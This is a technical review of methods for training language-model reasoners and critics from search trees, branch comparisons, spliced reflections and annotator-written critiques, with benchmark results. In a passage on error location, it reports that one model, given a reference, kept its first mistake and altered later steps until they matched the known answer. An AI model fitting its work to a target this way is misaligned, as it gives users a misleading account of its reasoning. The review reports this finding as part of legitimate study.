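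Sampling several continuations from the same partial solution gives a more local comparison. The quantity of interest is the advantage, which is the expected reward after a particular step minus the expected reward from the prefix before it:

A(p, a) = Q(p, a) − V(p)

The three siblings after the $30 step have values of 1, 0.75 and 0. Their average, 0.58, can serve as an estimate of V(p). The right tax step then has an advantage of 0.42, the vaguer step "Now add the tax to the sale price" has 0.17, and the wrong tax step has −0.58. The training update adds up their effects:

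A(p, a₁) × ∇log π(a₁ | x, p) + A(p, a₂) × ∇log π(a₂ | x, p) + A(p, a₃) × ∇log π(a₃ | x, p)

Each ∇log π term is the change in the weights that would make that step more likely. The update therefore makes the actor more likely to produce the first two steps and less likely to produce the third. If the vaguer step had been paired with "10% of 30 is 3" as preference data, it would have been the rejected step, even though three of its four completions succeed.

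The prefix's gradient contributions cancel here too, because its ∇log π term is the same for all three siblings and their advantages sum to zero. The cancellation is exact when the siblings are weighted equally, but not when an algorithm weights solutions by length.

*GPO* (2025), which introduces a method for training on the critical steps of a solution, shows that step-level DPO has the same best actor as a reinforcement learning objective that weights each step's log probability by exp(A / β), where A is the step's advantage. This holds if the frozen copy of the actor writes both continuations of a shared prefix and the one with the larger advantage is always preferred. With β at 0.5, the weights for the three siblings are 2.30, 1.40 and 0.31.

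The methods can still differ in practice, because the theorem assumes the true advantages and a search has only a few rollouts per step to estimate them. *GPO*'s version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven scores it reports for the comparison, by 1.05 to 6.67 points. The largest gain, from 20.00% to 26.67%, would be only two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

*DeepSearch* and *CATPO* both grow their trees during reinforcement learning, so the comparisons reflect the actor as it changes. This requires extra rollouts throughout training. When siblings all succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and they provide no signal. *CATPO*'s self-criticism is meant to provide one in these cases.

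Yang and colleagues also report that nearly all methods use the Monte Carlo approach, which assigns credit only once the final reward is known. Comparing siblings narrows down where the credit belongs, but it is still a Monte Carlo method because each sibling's value is an average of final outcomes.

### Joining a wrong branch to a right one

Preferences and returns teach an actor to avoid a bad step, but not how to recover from one. To teach recovery, a program can join a wrong branch to a correct one with a sentence of reflection in between, so that the actor trains on a mistake followed by its correction.

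Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, apply this to agents in three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent buys products, in SciWorld it carries out school science tasks, and in TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft. The environment gives a reward between 0 and 1 only when the task ends. They build the training examples as follows:

1. The actor explores each task with Monte Carlo tree search, trying four actions at each node and using eight rollouts for each value estimate.
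2. A program takes a bad path with a reward below 0.2 and a good path that shares its opening actions. The good path must score above 0.5 in the first round of training, above 0.7 in the second, and reach the top reward in the third.
3. The actor reads the bad path and picks out the first action that it recognises as a mistake.
4. The program cuts the bad path after that action and inserts one of ten reflections that people wrote in advance.
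5. It then adds the good branch, starting from the point where the two paths had split.
6. The actor trains on the result, but the loss covers only the reflection and the good actions, so it doesn't learn to repeat the bad ones.

The third step makes the cut depend on the actor's current ability. A weak actor may notice a mistake only several actions after making it, and a better one will notice it sooner. Yuan and colleagues repeat the whole process three times so that corrections can come earlier as the actor improves.

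Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across the three environments from 20.00 to 70.71. A variant that kept the entire bad path and placed the reflection at its end reached 62.36. Both versions also trained on good paths, so the 8.35-point difference is fairly direct evidence that the position of the cut matters. The gap was widest on TextCraft, where the main version completed 78 of the 100 test tasks and the variant completed 66.

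Splicing is less natural for agents than for mathematics. A wrong line about sales tax changes nothing outside the text, so the actor can write a better one. An agent's wrong action may have used up materials or moved the agent to another page, but the environment's responses in the good branch were recorded without those changes. Yuan and colleagues require the spliced path to have the same reward as the good one, which may not hold if the agent can't undo its mistake. Cutting early reduces the problem because fewer bad actions come before the switch.

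Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Mulberry*, use a simpler construction for questions about images. Four models, including GPT-4o, build each tree together and jointly score its steps. Once the search has found a correct path, the program picks one of its steps at random and looks for a negative sibling, which is the one with the lowest score on a formula much like UCT. It then places the negative sibling and a fixed sentence before the correct step. With Huang and colleagues' example sentence, the shirt problem would give:

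```
25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30.
10% of 40 is 4.                                  <- negative sibling
The previous reasoning step is wrong and let's rethink it again.
10% of 30 is 3.                                  <- correct step
30 + 3 is 33.
```

The lowest-scoring sibling may still be correct. If the tree contained only "10% of 30 is 3" and "Now add the tax to the sale price", the same rule would choose the vaguer step and label it a mistake. Huang and colleagues also write the training loss over the entire path, so it trains the model to produce the wrong step along with the correction. *Agent-R* avoids this by leaving the bad actions out of the loss.

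Mulberry's training data raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 39.7 to 50.7 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which was not used in the search. Very little of this improvement seems to come from self-correction. Only 15,000 of the 260,000 questions supplied reflection examples, and in Huang and colleagues' test these examples raised accuracy on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, from 50.9% to 51.7%. Most of the improvement must come from the ordinary correct paths, some of which GPT-4o helped to write.

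These examples have the same format as the ones Wu and colleagues built from planted errors. Small models trained on those learned to correct planted mistakes much better than their own. *Agent-R* handles this problem better than *Mulberry* because the actor generates all the mistakes it trains on, and generates them again in each round. *Mulberry*'s mistakes come from a group of four models, and two of the models it trained weren't in that group.

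More recent methods combine reflection with other kinds of training. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes LoongReflect, which adds reinforcement learning on final outcomes to supervised reflections, and ReflectRL, which is meant to carry what a model learns from reflecting on failures into its direct reasoning. *Agent-Reflex* extracts reusable skills once per environment instead of rewriting every failed path.

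### What a number, a preference and a sentence teach

The same mistake in the shirt problem can reach the actor in several forms.

| Signal | In the shirt problem | What the actor still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "10% of 40 is 4" has a value of 0 | Which step would have been better |
| Preference | "10% of 30 is 3" ranks above "10% of 40 is 4" | How much better it is, and whether it is right |
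| Fixed reflection | The wrong step, a note that it is wrong, then the right step | Why the step is wrong |
| Written critique | "The tax applies to the sale price, not to the original price" | How to redo the calculation |

An ordinary preference pair discards the size of the difference between two values. Values of 1 and 0.75 produce the same kind of pair as values of 1 and 0, although the first gap could easily be noise when each value comes from four rollouts. Xie and colleagues' visit counts and *CPL*'s advantage estimates both restore some of that information.

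Numbers and preferences change how likely the actor is to write a step. A written reflection becomes part of the text the actor reads, so it can change what the actor does afterwards, provided the actor has learned to produce one at the right moment.

*Agent-R* compares its method with ETO, which trains an agent on successful examples and then applies DPO to pairs of good and bad paths. ETO averaged 65.12 across the three environments, 5.59 points below Agent-R. On a separate measure of how well agents revise their mistakes, ETO scored 13.08 and Agent-R 46.75. The two methods used different training data, so these gaps can't be attributed entirely to the form of the training signal. Still, the much wider gap in revision is what one would expect if preferences mainly teach an agent to avoid mistakes and spliced examples teach it to recover from them.

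The wording of the reflection probably contributes little to this result. *Agent-R* uses the same ten stock reflections for every kind of mistake in three very different environments. An actor trained on them can learn when to stop and switch, but must infer the reason from the actions that follow.

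## How does an annotator model write a critique from two branches?

In *MMC*, the annotator model writes the reasons that *Agent-R*'s stock reflections leave out. Liu and colleagues include their full prompt for this step, so readers can easily see how much help the annotator gets.

### What the annotator reads

The prompt contains the question, a correct solution called the "standard answer", and the failed solution. A program has already cut both solutions at the branch point. For the shirt problem, the annotator would receive this:

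| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | A $40 shirt is 25% off. What does it cost after 10% tax? |
| Standard answer, part 1 | 25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30. |
| Standard answer, part 2 | 10% of 30 is 3. 30 + 3 is 33. |
| Model's solution, part 1 | 25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30. |
| Model's solution, part 2 | 10% of 40 is 4. 30 + 4 is 34. |

A note below the solutions adds that the first parts match and that the second part of the standard answer is "of higher quality" than the model's. This gives the annotator no reason to question the discount step and identifies which ending to criticise. Oddly, the note leaves out that the model's final answer is wrong, which the search has already established.

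The annotator still reads both solutions in full, so only the note and the cut focus the comparison on the steps after the paths split. If the paths split at the very start, as with the tax-first mistake, there are no steps before the cut and the note doesn't narrow the comparison.

### What the annotator may and may not write

The prompt lists five criteria:

- Correctness: the numbers, formulas and calculations are right.
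- Logical clarity: the reasoning goes step by step and is easy to follow.
- Use of the image: the solution refers correctly to what the image shows.
- Coverage: the solution answers every part of the question and explains enough.
- Soundness: each step has a justification, and the solution skips no reasoning.

Some of these have little to do with why an answer is wrong. Under coverage, the annotator could object that the shirt solution never explains what the $4 is for. That's fair, but it wouldn't help the actor reach $33. The annotator's instructions are also to find faults in general, not the first one, so it can give a complaint about style the same weight as the real mistake.

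The annotator must not mention the standard answer or the comparison, because the critic will never have a standard answer. A critique such as "unlike the standard answer, this solution taxes $40" would train the critic to cite a text that doesn't exist.

The annotator also must not reveal the right answer, so the actor has to redo the calculation. It can write "the tax applies to the sale price" but not "the answer should be $33." It's less clear whether "the tax should be $3" breaks the rule. In one geometry example, the trained critic corrects the actor's z + 4 = 8 to z + 4 = 7, which leaves the actor almost nothing to work out.

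Finally, the annotator must not comment on correct parts and may list at most five points. If it finds no fault, it returns the fixed text "No corrections needed." An annotator that overlooks the mistake can therefore approve a wrong solution. Liu and colleagues later discard critiques that don't help the actor correct its answer, which should remove most such approvals.

### What goes into the dataset

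Each record has four fields: the question, one solution, a label of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and the critique. The shirt problem could supply these two records:

```
Question:   A $40 shirt is 25% off. What does it cost after 10% tax?
Solution:   25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30.
            10% of 40 is 4.
            30 + 4 is 34.
Label:      0
Critique:   The tax applies to the sale price, not to the original price.
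```

Question:   A $40 shirt is 25% off. What does it cost after 10% tax?
Solution:   25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30.
            10% of 30 is 3.
            30 + 3 is 33.
Label:      1
Critique:   No corrections needed.
```

The records leave out the reference path and the branch point, so the critic trains without the annotator's hints.

Solutions with the right answer receive a fixed text without any model reading them first, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as flawless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions by three leading models to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The share may well be lower in *MMC*, because many of its questions are easier, but nobody has measured it.

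Xi and colleagues are more careful with correct solutions. Their annotator checks every step without hints, and they keep the solution only if the annotator accepts them all. A rejection means that either the reasoning or the annotator is wrong, and they discard the example in both cases.

### The actor as its own annotator

In *MMC*, the actor critiques its own solutions so that the critic doesn't pick up answers from a stronger model. The only outside information is the known answer that the program uses to mark each solution right or wrong.

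For annotation, Liu and colleagues lower the actor's temperature from 0.7 to 0, so the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes the critiques repeatable but doesn't help keep out a stronger model's answers. It also means each pair of branches yields one critique, and if that critique is poor, running the same prompt again won't produce a better one.

A weakness of self-annotation is that the annotator shares the actor's blind spots. If the actor has wrongly learned that shops charge tax on the original price, it may compare both branches and still miss the error in the $4. The reference puts "10% of 30" in the prompt, which may help the model find the error but doesn't guarantee that it will.

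### Is a difference easier to find than an error?

To find an error without help, a model has to check every step, and each check is a small problem to solve. A reference gives the model something to compare the steps against, and the branch point reduces the number of steps it has to check. If a ten-step solution diverges from the reference after its seventh step, the annotator only has to examine the last three, provided the mistake comes after the split.

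Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested part of this argument in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. They asked six models to name the first wrong step in solutions known to be wrong, under three conditions. In the first, the model was given only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it was also given the dataset's correct solution, which might use a different method. In the third, the model first rewrote the correct solution to follow the wrong one as closely as possible, and used the rewrite as its reference.

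The test used 1,002 solutions to school word problems from a dataset called VtG and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, a set of step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which each model named the right step. Random guessing gives 18.3% on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K.

| Model | VtG: no reference | VtG: correct solution | VtG: rewritten | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: correct solution | PRM800K: rewritten |
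|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

For five of the six models, a correct solution helped on both datasets, and one rewritten to closely match the original usually helped more. This result comes closest to the missing comparison between branches and complete solutions, because the rewritten solution resembles a sibling branch in keeping the original method and changing only what it must.

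Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which errors the models would locate. The most informative feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, was how well the reference matched the wrong solution up to the first error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself accounted for only 1.1%. Both results favour the idea behind *MMC*. The two solutions in a tree match word for word up to the branch point, and the annotator may not need to be an especially good solver.

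A reader might object to relying heavily on the comparison, because a model has to find the mistake before it can rewrite the solution. Part of the improvement may come from having two attempts at the same task. The open models in the test also have at least 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as *MMC*'s annotators. The test covers only locating the error, whereas an annotator also has to explain it.

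Even with the best reference, no model scored above 65% on VtG or 52% on PRM800K, whose solutions average 13.3 steps. The models had particular trouble with errors that came from misreading the question, which they tended to place much later than they occurred.

When Qwen2.5-Math used a reference to rewrite a solution, it often left the first mistake in place and changed the later steps until they gave the right answer. In the shirt problem, this would mean keeping the $4 tax and then inventing a reason to subtract a dollar. Branches from a tree avoid this failure because the actor writes the correct branch without seeing the known answer, so it can't adjust its steps to match.

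### Annotators with other kinds of help

Xi and colleagues built their dataset of 76,321 critiques with a procedure they call AutoMathCritique. Llama 3 8B writes the solutions, and GPT-4o annotates them. The amount of help GPT-4o gets depends on the source of the error.

- If the actor failed on an ordinary attempt, GPT-4o sees a correct solution and has to find the error itself.
- If the actor redid the end of a correct solution and failed, GPT-4o also learns where the error probably starts. This is close to what *MMC*'s annotator knows.
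- If the actor planted an error on purpose, GPT-4o learns exactly where it is and what kind of error it is. The actor chooses from a list of common mistakes, continues to a final answer, and gets up to 16 attempts to produce a wrong one.

GPT-4o either reads the whole solution and then identifies the first error, or checks the steps one at a time and stops at the first error. Xi and colleagues consider the second method easier. Crowdworkers then checked five random samples of 100 records each and judged 1.2% of the records low quality. That rate is low, but the records had already passed a filter that tests whether each critique helps the actor.

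These critiques can contain the answer. In one example, the task is to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The solution rewrites the inequality as (x + 2)² < 16, and the critique correctly points out that the right side should still be 20. The critique also gives the correct count, 2, which *MMC*'s prompt would forbid.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, present SCRIT, which also relies on self-annotation but with a much larger model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques solutions from seven other models and then trains on its own critiques. Its reference is a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem, so the two solutions may share no steps at all. To cope with this, the annotator works in four stages, which might go as follows for the shirt:

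1. It studies the reference and notes the main ideas and likely pitfalls: the discount changes the price on which the shop charges tax.
2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error: the $30 is right, but the $4 is not.
3. It gives a verdict: the solution is wrong, and the first error is in step 2.
4. It keeps the steps before the error and completes the solution: 10% of 30 is 3, so the price is $33.

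The training data leaves out the notes from the first stage but includes the corrected solution, so SCRIT's critic learns to solve problems as well as to criticise. Before training, the same model checks each corrected solution without a reference, and Tang and colleagues keep only the critiques whose corrections it accepts. Of 665,000 critiques, 342,000 passed. The pass rate was 91.8% on school word problems but only 27.1% on olympiad problems, so the procedure supplies the fewest examples for the problems that critics find hardest.

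In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closer to *MMC*'s scale with a small annotator that compares a solution with the full correct one. They also forbid the annotator to mention the correct solution. It analyses each step and ends with "True" or "False", and they keep the critique if this verdict matches the outcome label. This is a weak test because an annotator that can see the right answer can reach the right verdict with a wrong explanation. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on these critiques alone gave no advantage. Choosing among 16 solutions with it gave 55.5% accuracy, against 55.7% for picking the most common answer. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the verifier's result to 58.2%.

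*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) uses the same basic design for tutoring data. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a correct solution and a possibly wrong one, names the first wrong step and corrects the solution from there. Before this, a language model rewrites all solutions into a standard step-by-step format, which removes some of the differences in wording that a tree avoids by construction.

| Source | Annotator | Help it gets | What it writes |
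|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The 7B actor itself | A correct solution that shares a prefix, with the branch point | Up to five faults |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-4o | A correct solution or details of the error, depending on the source | Feedback on steps up to the first error |
| Tang and colleagues | The 72B model that later trains on the critiques | A random correct solution | Feedback on steps, a verdict and a corrected solution |
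| Yang, Guo and colleagues | A small general-purpose model | The dataset's correct solution | An analysis of every step and a verdict |
| *From Solver to Tutor* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A correct solution | The first wrong step and a corrected solution from there |

*MMC*'s critiques are by far the shortest, which may handicap its critic. The critic has to work out that "the tax applies to the sale price" from the wrong solution alone, and its training examples don't show the checks of earlier steps that might help it do so. *DeepCritic* (2025) makes the related complaint that existing critic models' comments on each step are often brief and merely repeat the solution's reasoning. To address this, it has Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step and then write a deeper critique of that first critique. Nobody has compared short and long critiques written from the same branches, so we don't know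 whether *MMC*'s critic would benefit from longer ones.

### Critiques written with and without a reference

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reference improves training data. They had the same model critique the same solutions in three ways: with a reference, without one, and after planting an error in a correct solution. They then trained a critic on each set of critiques and measured how often its corrected solution was right. They also measured how well it located the first error, using an F1 score that balances results on wrong and correct solutions and requires a valid correction.

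| Training data | Correct after critique (%) | Error location (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Critiques without a reference | about 55.1 | about 38.7 |
| Critiques with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Training on critiques written without a reference barely improved the critic's ability to locate errors, while training on critiques written with one added 7.3 points. Training on planted errors gave the worst result on the first measure, 49.0%, which was below the untrained model. Tang and colleagues found that the planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. Without a reference, the annotator often approved wrong solutions, which they call "rubber-stamping".

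This is good evidence that a reference helps, since the problems and solutions were the same throughout. It doesn't completely isolate the reference's effect, because the annotator with a reference also had an extra stage of analysis. That annotator didn't always use the reference well, either. In some cases it approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one because the answer didn't match.

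Yeadon and colleagues found the same split between judging the answer and judging the reasoning. Eight models looked for errors in the physics solutions, first without a reference answer and later with a final answer described as known to be correct, but no worked solution for reference. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share caught rose by 29.9 percentage points. For solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the share caught fell by 8.3 points, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

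In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models false answers presented as correct. The models flagged a wrong solution 65.9 points less often when the false answer matched its conclusion, and flagged a sound solution 58 points more often when the false answer contradicted it. In 82.9% of these new objections to sound solutions, the models blamed a step in the reasoning, although every step was right.

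A full worked solution can mislead in the same way. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that models marking physics answers gave some correct answers almost no marks after reading a deliberately false solution. They still ranked the answers fairly well. The correlation between Claude's ranking and the human one was 0.719 with the false solution, compared with 0.885 with a correct one.

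*MMC*'s prompt presents one branch as better and instructs the annotator to find faults in the other. This works as long as the answer key is right. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from a well-known benchmark and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. If the key were wrong, the search would choose a faulty path as the reference, and the annotator would have to explain what is wrong with a correct one.

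## Does a critic trained on these critiques help?

In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding a critic trained on branch comparisons raised the accuracy of every actor on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 15.9 points. It is harder to say how much of that gain comes from the critiques, because an actor that tries a problem again will sometimes get it right without help. Liu and colleagues face the same difficulty before training, when they choose which critiques to keep.

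### Which critiques pass the filter

For each wrong solution, the actor receives the question, its own solution and the critique, and rewrites the solution ten times. If at least three rewrites reach the right answer, the critique stays in the dataset. Correct solutions, which have a fixed critique, skip this test.

If each rewrite succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a critique passes with probability:

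1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8

| Success rate of each rewrite | Chance that the critique passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% |

The filter measures how often the actor succeeds after reading a critique. Liu and colleagues include no control in which the actor rewrites its solution without one, so they can't tell how much the critique contributed. Suppose the actor would fix its $34 answer to the shirt problem half the time if simply asked for a revision. The filter would then pass a useless critique, such as "explain the steps more clearly", 95% of the time. On a hard problem, it would discard a critique that raises the success rate from 1% to 10% 93% of the time.

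The filter should therefore remove useless critiques much more reliably on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose half the critiques are useful before filtering. On an easy problem, where rewrites succeed 30% of the time after a useless critique and 50% after a useful one, about 60% of the critiques that pass are useful. On a hard problem, where those rates are 5% and 30%, about 98% are. But only 62% of the useful critiques pass on the hard problem, compared with 95% on the easy one. This loss adds to the search's existing lean towards moderately difficult problems.

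One remedy is to have the actor also rewrite each solution without a critique, and keep only the critiques that beat this baseline. Ten rewrites with the critique and ten without would be too few, because at success rates around 30%, the difference would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even with 40 of each, it would be about 10. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which also scores critiques by the rewrites they lead to, acknowledges that its five rewrites per critique may not be enough for an accurate estimate.

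*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) includes the missing control, a second attempt without a critique, though it tests agents and uses a different critic. On the shopping task WebShop, late in training, a second attempt raised the average reward by 0.23 without a critique and by 7.54 with the critic's guidance. Both had the same limit on generated text. The critic's advantage also held on a second task and at earlier stages of training. This is encouraging for critiques in general, but it doesn't show how often *MMC*'s actor succeeds when it retries without a critique.

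The filter can also reject an accurate critique. In a geometry example from Liu and colleagues' error analysis, the trained critic correctly points out that the actor has mixed up two sides of a triangle, but the actor still gets the problem wrong. If the same thing happened while they were building the dataset, the filter would discard the accurate critique.

### Training the critic and running the loop

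The critic starts as Qwen2-VL-7B, the same model as one of the two actors used in the search. It learns to write the critique and to estimate whether the solution is right. For the estimate, Liu and colleagues add a score head, a small network that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a number v̂ between 0 and 1. The loss has two parts:

L_total = L_text + λ × L_score

L_text = −Σ log P(c_t | question, solution, c_1 … c_(t−1))

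L_score = −[v log v̂ + (1 − v) log(1 − v̂)]

Here c_t is the t-th token of the critique, v is the outcome label, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The text loss falls as the critic assigns a higher probability to the annotator's words. The score loss falls as the estimate approaches the label. For the shirt solution that ends in $34, v is 0, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a score loss of 2.30, and an estimate of 0.1 gives 0.11.

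In use, the actor and the critic work in a loop:

1. The actor writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and produces a score and a critique.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold γ, the loop stops and the solution stands.
4. Otherwise the actor rewrites the solution with the critique in its prompt, and the loop returns to the second step.

Liu and colleagues allow up to five rounds but don't report γ or λ. The choice of γ matters a good deal, because a high threshold sends more correct solutions back to the actor, which may spoil them, while a low one lets more wrong solutions through.

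The actor is prompted to treat the critique as helpful suggestions "rather than strict rules" and to keep the original style. This partly protects the actor from mistaken critiques, but also makes good ones easier to ignore.

### Results by actor and benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested the critic on seven sets of questions with images. MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse cover mathematics, ScienceQA covers science, and ChartQA covers charts. M3CoT has multi-step problems from several fields, and MMStar tests general image understanding. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the critic.

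| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 57.8 → 73.7 | 67.6 → 76.2 | 57.6 → 70.6 |
| ScienceQA | 80.1 → 91.7 | 81.6 → 92.1 | 88.4 → 93.3 |
| MathVista | 58.2 → 68.1 | 68.2 → 73.6 | 58.3 → 67.3 |
| MathVerse | 31.9 → 39.0 | 49.2 → 49.6 | 37.0 → 41.9 |
| MathVision | 16.3 → 22.4 | 25.1 → 27.5 | 18.4 → 23.7 |
| ChartQA | 83.0 → 85.9 | 87.3 → 89.1 | 83.3 → 85.5 |
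| MMStar | 60.7 → 60.9 | 63.9 → 64.4 | 61.5 → 62.1 |

The gains average 7.7 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 4.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.7 for InternVL2-8B. InternVL2-8B gained more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though the training data include errors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and no solutions from InternVL2-8B. So the critic has learned something that carries over between models, perhaps because models of this size make similar mistakes. This weakens one argument for the method, that a critic needs to be trained on its own actor's mistakes.

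Because the starting scores differ so much, the results are easier to compare as the share of errors removed. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the critic removed 58% of the errors on ScienceQA, 38% on M3CoT and 24% on MathVista, but only 10% on MathVerse and 7% on MathVision, where the actor is weakest. On MMStar it removed almost none.

The choice of training questions may explain some of this pattern. Liu and colleagues took them from MathV360k and the training sets of ChartQA and M3CoT, and they state that these share sources with the training sets of their benchmarks. The critic therefore practised on questions similar to the test questions, though not necessarily on the test questions themselves. This fits the large gain on M3CoT, although the gain on ChartQA is small. A useful control would have trained the actor on correct solutions to the same questions, without any critic. If that gave a similar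 improvement, familiarity with the questions would explain most of the result.

A smaller actor benefits less from the critic. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the critic added 2.2 points on MathVision, 0.5 on MathVerse and 8.7 on M3CoT, compared with 6.1, 7.1 and 15.9 for the 7B version. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker ability to follow instructions. Another possible reason is that they selected critiques for their effect on 7B models, so the dataset may contain corrections that only a 7B model can carry out.

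Research on code supports the first explanation. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired actors and critics of three sizes before training any of them, and gave the critics the results of running the programs. Averaged over the critics, revision lowered the 7B actor's success rate by 7% and the 14B actor's by 3%, but raised the 32B actor's by 27%. These are relative changes to low success rates on a hard benchmark, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

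### Most of the gain comes in one round

Liu and colleagues also report Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista after each round of rewriting and the number of solutions the critic sent back for that round.

| | First answer | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 | Rewrite 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 58.2 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Solutions sent back | – | 335 | 170 | 137 | 115 |

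The first rewrite accounts for 7.8 of the 9.9 points. Researchers usually test on a 1,000-question subset of MathVista. If Liu and colleagues did too, the actor began with 418 wrong answers, and the critic accepted at least 83 of them on first review. Before the last rewrite, 321 answers were still wrong and the critic sent back only 115 solutions, so it accepted at least 206 wrong answers. At that stage, missed errors are a bigger obstacle than failed rewrites, and more rounds wouldn't fix them.

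Xie, Chen and colleagues describe repeated revision with two probabilities. A correct solution stays correct with probability p_cc, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability p_cw. If a is the current accuracy, the accuracy after another round is:

a_next = a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

In the paper's example of a strong critic, the actor keeps a correct solution correct 90% of the time (p_cc = 0.9) and fixes a wrong one 30% of the time (p_cw = 0.3). Starting at 10%, accuracy rises to 36%, then 52%, then 61%, and levels off at 75%. With the weak critic (p_cc = 0.7, p_cw = 0.15), accuracy can't rise above 33%, mainly because the actor keeps turning correct solutions into wrong ones.

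The formula doesn't fit *MMC*'s loop exactly, because solutions leave the loop once the critic accepts them. But it shows why the number of correct solutions that become wrong matters, and Liu and colleagues report only the net accuracy. The 7.8-point gain in the first round could come from 78 corrections and no losses per 1,000 problems, or from 120 corrections and 42 losses.

### Which part of the training does the work

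Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, again with Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista.

| Critic | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No critic | 58.2 |
| The untrained model as critic | 58.9 |
| Trained on all the critiques | 63.3 |
| Trained on the filtered critiques | 64.8 |
| Trained on the filtered critiques, with the score head | 68.1 |

Training on the critiques adds 4.4 points, the filter adds 1.5, and the score head adds 3.3. The filter's gain is the least certain. It amounts to 15 more correct answers on 1,000 questions, and the actor samples its answers at random, so a single run of each version can't rule out luck. On the other hand, filtering makes the dataset smaller, which should have hurt the critic if the discarded critiques had been good.

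The score head learns only from outcome labels and needs no branches or annotator. A third of the 9.2-point improvement over the untrained critic therefore comes from teaching the critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Adding a score head to a critic that has never trained on written critiques might achieve that part of the improvement with less work, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

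*MMC* comes closest to controlling for second attempts in its test with an untrained critic. This critic also lets the actor revise its work but adds only 0.7 points, which is good evidence that the loop needs a trained critic. It is weaker evidence about whether retries alone help, because an untrained critic may approve nearly everything and so trigger few rewrites.

The 4.4-point gain shows that training on the critiques helps. But there was no comparison set of critiques written from complete solutions, so we can't tell whether comparing branches is what made these critiques good.

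### What the same computation could buy

The loop uses more computation than a single answer. Judging from the numbers of solutions sent back, and again assuming 1,000 questions, the actor wrote about 1.8 solutions per question and the critic about 1.6 critiques. A fair baseline would be majority voting, in which the actor solves each problem three or four times and gives its most common answer, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. They do compare their 7B models with much larger ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the critic scores 73.6% on MathVista, against 63.8% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was tested without any such loop.

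Two studies of critics for text-only mathematics include a comparison with majority voting, and both use critics trained by reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* compares the two methods using the same number of generated texts. On competition problems, K rounds of solution, critique and rewrite, followed by a vote, beat a vote over 3K separate solutions.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that depend on the actor, the model that solves the problems. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved 14.4% in one attempt. One rewrite after a critique raised this to 21.2%, more than a vote over eight solutions (19.2%) but less than a vote over 64 (23.3%). A model of the same size trained to reason at length went from 49.1% to 56.3% with a rewrite, but a vote over eight solutions reached 61.6%.

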